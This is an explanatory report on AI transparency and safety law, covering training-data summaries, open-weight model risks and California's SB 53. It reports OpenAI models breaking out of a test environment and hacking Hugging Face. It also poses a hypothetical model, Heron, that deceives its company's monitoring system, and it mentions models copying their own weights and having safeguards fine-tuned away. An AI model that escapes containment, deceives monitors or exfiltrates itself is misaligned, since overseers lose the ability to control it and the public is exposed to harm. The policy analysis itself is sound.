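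A safety researcher can see that earlier OpenAI models generated some of Astra's training data, which could help explain traits Astra shares with them. But neither company says how much of its data was synthetic or whether the data included the tests it later used to evaluate the model. The form's section on illegal content doesn't cover legal but dangerous material, such as published research on pathogens, so a researcher can't use it to judge whether a developer tried to keep such knowledge out of the model.

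### Compliance in 2026

The largest developers did not comply with the European deadline at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models without meaningful summaries. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

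The researchers scored these five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 received 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered one question about data sources with a statement that it follows the laws on personal information.

These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, so a high score doesn't always mean that a reader learns much. Bria AI, which said it used only licensed data, had to disclose little and still received an A for usefulness. The researchers also chose the scoring weights themselves, and one researcher scored each document before another checked it, so no document received two independent scores. Even so, the gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is too wide for these choices to explain.

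The threat of fines seems to have changed when companies publish their summaries. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before enforcement began. By contrast, the summaries for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are dated no later than the models' release.

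The researchers now run a public tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. By autumn 2026 it listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Opus 5 had a C and a D+. The highest grades went to small developers, led by the French company Pleias.

Voluntary openness and compliance with the duty to publish a summary evidently don't always go together. The tracker's list of missing summaries includes recent models from IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the Transparency Index, while xAI, which tied for last, has published a summary for Grok 4.5.

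Some of the 46 cases may be disputes about which models a summary covers. OpenAI writes that its Astra disclosures apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several models only if the content is identical and the provider specifies each model. According to the tracker, which cites Euractiv, the AI Office is investigating compliance.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

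xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets were trade secrets and that forcing it to reveal them would destroy their value, which would amount to taking private property without compensation. In its request for a preliminary injunction, which Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes, xAI said the law "hands competitors a roadmap". It also argued that the law was too vague and violated the First Amendment by compelling speech.

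Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own in a "generalized, abstract" way, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). According to PPC Land, a trade publication, xAI had not claimed, for example, that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive.

The free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, but Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which gets less protection. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he agreed with the state that the information helps consumers evaluate AI models. MLex (2026) reports that he still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. An injunction required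 a likelihood of success, and he did not have enough information to conclude that success was likely.

The March order left the law in force but did not decide whether it is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. On 22 July, the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief there in support of greater transparency, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups also backed the state, in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

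### What came out in court

Lawsuits have revealed details that neither law requires developers to publish. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company over its use of their books. In a June 2025 order, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Books3, a collection of about 197,000 books, and from two much larger pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

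The Claude 4 system card, which Anthropic had published a month earlier, listed only broad categories of data and mentioned neither the pirate libraries nor the scanning. Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

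The European form might not have revealed the same facts. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets larger than 300 billion tokens, so it would not have to name Books3, which would contain about 20 billion at 100,000 tokens per book. The "acquired physical texts" in the Opus 5 summary may be scanned books like those in the court order, but Anthropic doesn't say what they were, how many it acquired or how it used them.

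The US government's antitrust case against Google also produced evidence about training data. In Google's *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3* (2024), an internal draft that became an exhibit, staff estimated that filtering had removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in one part of the data. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified that publishers' AI opt-outs applied to DeepMind but not to the AI in Google's search engine, according to The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs*. A publisher could have opted out without realising that Google might still train other models on its pages.

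Litigation is a slow and uneven way to get information about training data. It reaches only companies that are sued, much of the evidence stays sealed, and a settlement can end the inquiry before trial.

### How much detail to require

Developers have the strongest case for secrecy about their data mix and filtering methods, which the European form doesn't require them to disclose. A list of crawled domains is less revealing because competitors crawl much of the same web, though it could still point them to an unusually valuable source. xAI's "roadmap" argument would be more persuasive if the company had identified a secret that a high-level summary would expose.

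The *Bartz* settlement shows how much a copyright lawsuit can cost. A company that lists its training data honestly and in detail may attract claims that a vaguer rival avoids, including some it would eventually defeat. But the Commission says one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so under the EU AI Act a company can't justify leaving out information on the grounds that it would support a valid claim.

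The current summaries protect developers from both risks largely by omitting the details outsiders would need to check the summaries. As a partial remedy, the Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain, without having to publish the full list. This would reveal little to competitors and would help owners whose sites are too small to appear in the top 10%. However, the mechanism is voluntary, and an author whose book reached the developer through a pirate library would not know which domain to ask about.

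## Open-weight models after release

The EU requires developers to publish a summary of training data for open-weight models as well as closed ones, because the weights don't show what data the model was trained on. After release, a company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it, block some users and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this with copies people have already downloaded, so the tests it ran before release matter more.

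### Three releases compared

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026 and a new version in August. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models.

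| | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published | Published |
| Parameters | About 117 billion | 1.6 trillion | About 30 billion |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
| Amount of training data | "Trillions of tokens" | 33 trillion tokens | None found |
| Sources of training data | Subject areas only | Broad categories | Broad categories |
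| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Biology, chemistry and hacking | None found | Biology and chemistry |
| Tests after hostile retraining | Yes | None found | None found |
| Safety framework | Preparedness Framework | None published | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta says doesn't cover this model |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let anyone use, change, sell or pass on the files, and neither bans particular uses. Meta's earlier Llama licences did ban some uses. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed Meta's new licence as an improvement on those "janky" ones. The new licence also gives Meta a weaker legal claim against someone who misuses the model.

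DeepSeek is the most open of the three about engineering. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the number of layers, the learning rates and the batch sizes, the kind of details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. It also describes two techniques that kept training stable, although DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why they work. On data, the report lists only categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. In its model card, DeepSeek (2026) adds, without naming any source, that it used public information from the internet and licensed datasets, and that a small part of its later training data may draw on what users typed.

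The report's table of contents has no section on safety, and the card doesn't mention safety tests. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave DeepSeek an F overall and noted that the company had not published a safety framework. DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey. It may have tested V4 Pro for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results.

Meta trained Muse Glimmer by distillation, meaning that it learned from a larger model, Meta's Muse Spark. The model card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page describes the training data in one sentence, which lists public data, third-party data and information from Meta's products. Meta says the model falls outside its framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed the model's risks anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated all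 of them moderate or lower.

Meta based only the biology and chemistry rating on tests of Muse Glimmer itself. On the VCT benchmark, the model scored 37.0%, against 43.5% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 48.0% for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a test about laboratory protocols, it scored 80.2%, against 81.9% for Kimi K3. Meta inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0. A generally weaker model is probably weaker at hacking too, but Meta built Muse Glimmer specifically to carry out long tasks on its own, so a direct test would have been more convincing.

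### What a developer gives up

The company that runs a closed model receives every prompt, so it can log the exchange, search the logs for abuse and stop an answer before it reaches the user. The developer of a downloaded model does not receive the prompts. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, runs without any network connection. An army can run such a model on a classified network without the developer knowing.

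The developer also has no account to ban. Meta's model card says the model is not intended for people under 18, but if a teenager ran it at home, Meta wouldn't know and couldn't stop them.

Users of an open-weight model can choose whether to install a patch. In the first Muse Glimmer files, the template that formats messages for the model was faulty and could leave contradictory instructions about how much the model should reason. Meta corrected the template and told people with the old files to download them again. This was a minor fault, and most users would want the fix. But if a patch made the model refuse dangerous requests more often, the people most likely to abuse the model would have a reason to keep the old version.

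Recalling an open-weight model is even less practical. If OpenAI deleted gpt-oss from Hugging Face, everyone who already had the files would keep them, and the licence lets them share copies. By contrast, Anthropic could cut off access to its closed model Fable 5 because it controlled the service. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension in June 2026, within days of its public release.

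Finally, the developer loses control over fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. Companies fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as answering customers in a particular style, but the same method can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A closed developer can decline to offer fine-tuning, or inspect the examples first. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of open-weight models can easily reverse safeguards that the developer added by fine-tuning. It reports that offenders retrain downloaded image models on their own computers to produce child sexual abuse material.

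### Are open-weight models unmonitored?

Open-weight models are unmonitored, as critics often say, when they run on private computers. But much of their use happens elsewhere, largely because the best ones are so big. The August version of V4 Pro takes up 893 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*), and few people own hardware that can run it. The smallest version of Muse Glimmer takes up about 17 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card.

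Most people who want to use V4 Pro will therefore go through a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers, such as DeepSeek or the chipmaker NVIDIA. The host sees the prompts and can set its own rules. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) and *Muse Glimmer* (2026) both add the company's terms of service to the original licence. The V4 Pro page also lists the method of collecting training data as "Undisclosed", so a host doesn't necessarily know more about how the developer made the model.

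Hosts can log use and ban customers, as a closed developer can, but neither the MIT nor the Apache licence requires them to look for misuse or report it to the developer. A customer banned by one host can try another. A well-funded group can avoid hosts altogether by renting processors and running the model itself. The cloud company would know about the rental but wouldn't normally see the prompts.

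Download counts show roughly how far a model has spread. Hugging Face recorded 136,783 downloads in a month for one set of Muse Glimmer files. The number of users could be higher or lower, because one download may serve a whole company and one team may download the files many times. The figure also excludes downloads from Meta's other Muse Glimmer pages and any copies shared elsewhere, and it doesn't show how people used the model.

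Outsiders can see an altered version of an open-weight model only if its maker posts it. A user called arpecious (2026) offers a model called *Optime 30B* with the model card from Meta's Muse Glimmer attached. Anyone can find and test it, but the copied card describes the tests Meta ran on the original, regardless of what the uploader has done to the weights. Sharing sites can remove harmful versions. Kale and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar platforms generally prohibit models that can produce sexual images of children, but that enforcement varies.

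Outsiders can test open-weight models more easily than closed ones. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send questions to the developer's servers and needs the developer to keep its account open. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran the open-weight model V4 Pro on cloud processors it had access to, and published its results on 1 May, a week after the model came out. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not who is using it or for what.

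### OpenAI's worst-case test

An ordinary safety test examines a model as its developer releases it, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. The results can be misleading for an open-weight model, because an attacker may retrain it before using it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of the ways someone could modify the model.

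*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared these versions with other open and closed models.

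The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High in either area.

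This is stronger evidence than Meta or DeepSeek has offered. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training tools and expertise, so its failure to reach the threshold suggests that most of them would also have failed in August 2025. But attackers may have better methods years later, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the test and made the decision. It sensibly kept the retrained versions private, so outsiders can't examine them, but they can retrain gpt-oss themselves and see whether they get further.

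The comparison with existing open-weight models is less reassuring as a general rule. Releasing a model does little extra harm if it adds little to what people can already download. But every developer can make this argument about its own small improvement, and together those improvements can add up to a large one that nobody judged as a whole. A year after gpt-oss, Meta used a similar comparison for Muse Glimmer, reasoning that the model was unlikely to enable new threats because its abilities were in line with models of its size and below those of larger open-weight models.

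### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of when anyone will be able to download abilities that closed developers now restrict. DeepSeek estimates in its V4 report that the model's reasoning is about three to six months behind the best closed models. CAISI puts the overall gap at about eight months.

CAISI based its estimate on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

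pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then compared V4 Pro's ability with the abilities of American models released earlier. The closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

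On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best model in the main comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12 times as high.

The average conceals large differences between subjects, as these results from CAISI's evaluation show.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
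| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro is close to the best closed models on the first three benchmarks and far behind on the others, which largely explains why the estimates differ. According to CAISI, the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report make V4 Pro look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public, so a developer is much less likely to have trained on them, even by accident. The mathematics tests may also have become too easy to separate strong models.

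CAISI has a stake in the result because it belongs to a government competing with China in AI, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own published score on GPQA-Diamond. Its hacking score for V4 Pro is less certain because CAISI ran only a sample of the tasks and estimated the rest statistically. Eight months seems a better estimate than DeepSeek's for work such as software engineering, but it is probably too long for mathematics.

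The lag gives software companies time to find and repair flaws in their products. If an open-weight model matched the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview eight months after Anthropic restricted that model in April 2026, they would have until around the end of the year. This is only a rough guide, because CAISI's estimate is an average over five subjects, it compares models that the public could use, and hacking was one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

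Outsiders have tested more than the models' capability. In an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI also found security shortcomings, and warned that these and the models' censorship could put developers, consumers and American national security at risk. In a separate evaluation that included Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI scored how closely models' answers aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

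### The case for openness

CAISI's work is a good argument for open weights. DeepSeek's report described V4 Pro in flattering terms, and within a week CAISI had produced a more sober assessment without needing DeepSeek's help. Outside evaluators of a closed model usually can't be sure that the company hasn't changed it partway through the tests. A downloaded copy stays the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later. They can also study how the model's parameters produce a particular answer.

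Open weights also benefit users. A hospital or law firm can run Muse Glimmer on its own computers without sending its documents to an AI company. A business that builds a product on downloaded weights doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise its prices or retire the model.

Outsiders can use the weights to reproduce a model's behaviour, but they can't rebuild the model without its training data and code. Some developers publish more than the weights. IBM, the top scorer in the Transparency Index, also publishes a great deal about its data, computing power and tests, whereas DeepSeek publishes its weights but scored only 32.

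These benefits are strongest for models that don't let people do anything worse than they already could. The more dangerous a model is, the more its developer needs the controls it gives up by releasing the weights, and independent inspection afterwards can't restore them.

### The AI Act's exemptions

Open-weight developers have fewer duties under the AI Act than closed ones. Article 53(2) exempts them from keeping technical documentation ready for regulators and from giving information to companies that build products on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. It must also publish the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

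The exemption is based on the assumption that publishing the model provides much of the information its documentation would. This is true of the architecture, which anyone can inspect, but less so of the energy and computing power used in training, which the documentation would cover and the weights don't reveal.

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such developers must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. V4 Pro appears to be very close to the line. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters that are active at one time. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so

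6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

This covers only the first stage of training. The Act also counts later stages, which could easily take V4 Pro over the threshold, although a developer can contest the resulting presumption of systemic risk.

People who modify a model have few duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains another company's model normally becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

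### The rules for Chinese developers

DeepSeek has not published a safety framework, but it is subject to binding national rules in China. These require companies to register their algorithms, assess security before launch, label AI-generated content, keep records of where training data came from and make their models refuse certain requests. The Future of Life Institute reports that penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and, in serious cases, criminal charges. A national standard sets out how to carry out the security assessment. It is officially voluntary, but regulators use it when judging compliance with the binding rules.

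DeepSeek has therefore probably given Chinese regulators safety information about its public chatbot that people abroad haven't seen. That information may not cover the risks that OpenAI and Meta test for. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks or specifies how to assess them, although official guidance indicates that national standards are coming.

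The rules on generative AI also apply to services offered to the public in China. They don't cover someone in another country who downloads V4 Pro and runs it privately. But they may still affect the answers that person gets, since a model trained to avoid politically sensitive answers in China can keep avoiding them when run on a computer in Canada.

### What the proposed safeguards could do

Testing before release is the only proposal that can prevent a dangerous model from being released. To be useful, the tests have to include hostile fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI carried out. They can show what an attacker could achieve with current methods, but not with future ones. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin below the threshold, so that a somewhat better attack wouldn't push the model over it.

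In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a closed service and publishes the weights later. This lets it use its logs to find common kinds of misuse while it can still fix or withdraw the model. On 12 August, Willison noticed that the August version of V4 Pro was available only through a service, with no obvious announcement. The weights were on Hugging Face by the next day, too soon for the developer to learn much from its logs. Meta has a better opportunity because it first ran Muse Spark as a closed model and, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, plans an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. Months of logs would show Meta how people try to misuse the model through its service, but not what they could do by retraining it.

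Developers can also build in safeguards during training. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on examples of safe behaviour and penalised violations, which should deter casual misuse, but a determined user can undo this with further training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse because the model never learns it. However, a model can sometimes combine things it has learned to produce what was left out. In a harmless demonstration, Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of people with blonde hair and, separately, people wearing glasses. The models could then produce images of blonde people wearing glasses, although the training data contained none. Filtering out child abuse images may therefore not be enough if a model has learned about children and adult pornography separately.

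Kale and colleagues want more research on models that stop working properly when someone tries to retrain them for a forbidden purpose. Such tamper resistance would be the most valuable safeguard for open weights because it would be built into every copy. But existing methods often require developers to train on the material they want to block, which in this case is illegal to possess. Nobody has yet shown that these methods would withstand skilled attackers with plenty of time.

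Incident reporting can only reveal harm that somebody notices. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American hotline, received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child exploitation in the first half of 2025, according to Kale and colleagues. Victims, websites and police can clearly detect misuse without the developer's help, but the figure doesn't separate open-weight from closed models. Investigators would need something like a hidden watermark to trace an image or a cyberattack to a particular model, and people who have the weights can try to remove it. Developers can't recall a released model, but reports would help them decide whether to publish the next one.

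A law could place duties on hosts, which can still monitor some use of a model after its release. It could require companies that run models to keep logs and look for serious misuse, and companies that share models to remove versions built for abuse. This would work fairly well for V4 Pro, which few people can run at home, as long as enough countries adopted similar rules. It would do much less about Muse Glimmer, because a person who has downloaded it can run it on a laptop without a host.

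## State and European laws on safety disclosure

DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, but California's threshold is ten times higher. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and a summary of their tests. They report on internal use and serious incidents only to the state.

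### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a company once it starts training a general-purpose model that will take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The law calls such a company a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definitions are the same for open-weight and closed models.

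Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each model they release, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalties section covers only large developers, so the state would need another legal basis to fine smaller ones.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the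 federal government, so the law doesn't require developers to assess the risks of lawful military use.

Outsiders can't always tell which companies the law covers. A developer doesn't have to notify the state when it crosses the threshold, and training compute isn't among the facts it must publish. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that the law applies to a company.

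### One model under SB 53

A hypothetical company had $2 billion in revenue in 2026. In February 2027, it starts training a model called Heron, planning to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 requires the company to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. The company chooses its own thresholds and tests, but it must then follow its framework. It must also review the framework every year and justify any material change.

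In May the company's engineers start using Heron to write code. This doesn't trigger a public report, because SB 53 requires one only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. Instead, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must let only staff with a specific need to know see the summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's amendments, lawmakers removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

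In June an outside evaluator tests Heron. The test doesn't count as a release either, so the public still learns nothing, and the evaluator gets whatever information its contract provides for.

In July, Heron deceives the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office needs only a date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

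The office or the attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. A journalist can't obtain it with a public records request, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports. From January 2027 the office must also give the Legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

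When the company releases Heron to customers in September, it must already have published a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. Some of the required contents are basic information customers would expect, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. As a large developer, the company must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It doesn't have to publish the evaluators' own reports or the data behind the results.

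Under SB 53, the company may redact its published documents only to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But it doesn't have to send the original to the state, so a company that redacts too much may not get caught.

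A federal contract could also limit what the company discloses, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

### Penalties and the lawsuit against OpenAI

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. A false statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue.

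$1 million is 0.05% of annual revenue for the company that built Heron. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be 3%, or $60 million. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed up to $10 million per violation, according to the Legislature's analysis. Several violations could add up to a larger sum, but SB 53 doesn't define how to count them. A court would have to decide, for example, whether a report three months late is one violation or many. SB 53 also gives the state no power to delay a release or order better tests.

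These limits may be one reason Attorney General Rob Bonta used other laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The case concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Neither the CBS nor the AP report mentions a claim under SB 53. The suit also seeks $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

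Bonta alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Those reports are a substantial disclosure, but they cover one incident, and Bonta says there are 80 known incidents.

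### New York, Illinois and the EU

*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), describes New York's RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53, but with faster incident reporting and more detailed safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 also combines transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and adds independent audits. The EU relies more on reports to its AI Office.

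| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Similar to SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Models above 10²⁵ operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
| Public duties | Framework; report at each release | More detailed framework than SB 53 | Framework and transparency duties | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
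| Confidential duties | Internal-use assessments; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Incidents within 72 hours | Incident reports | Full framework and model report; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Unclear | Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
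| Dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Enacted by October 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The EU Code is more specific than SB 53 about what developers should do. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Evaluators should have enough access to assess the model's risks, which may include a version with few safeguards. A developer should also bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The developer's security plans must cover at least outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

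The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights is a cybersecurity breach, so the developer must report it within five days even if nobody is hurt, while California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. After the first report, the Code requires the developer to update the AI Office at least every four weeks and to send a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

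If the company in the example also sold Heron in Europe and followed the Code, the AI Office would receive a full report on the model's risks and safeguards. Californian officials would have the public summary and the confidential summaries of internal use. The AI Office would probably know more about Heron than they would. But the public might learn more from the Californian summary than from anything the company had to publish in Europe.

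OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines in which the Commission warns that companies in Meta's position may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about their methods.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce such requests with fines. Under the AI Act it can demand documents and information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office's reported investigation concerns training-data summaries, and it is unclear whether the Commission has opened a formal case over a developer's safety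 duties.

### Trust but verify

SB 53 grew out of the failure of an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose a new approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on the phrase "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices. Government bodies can then check the companies'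 claims and later write better rules.

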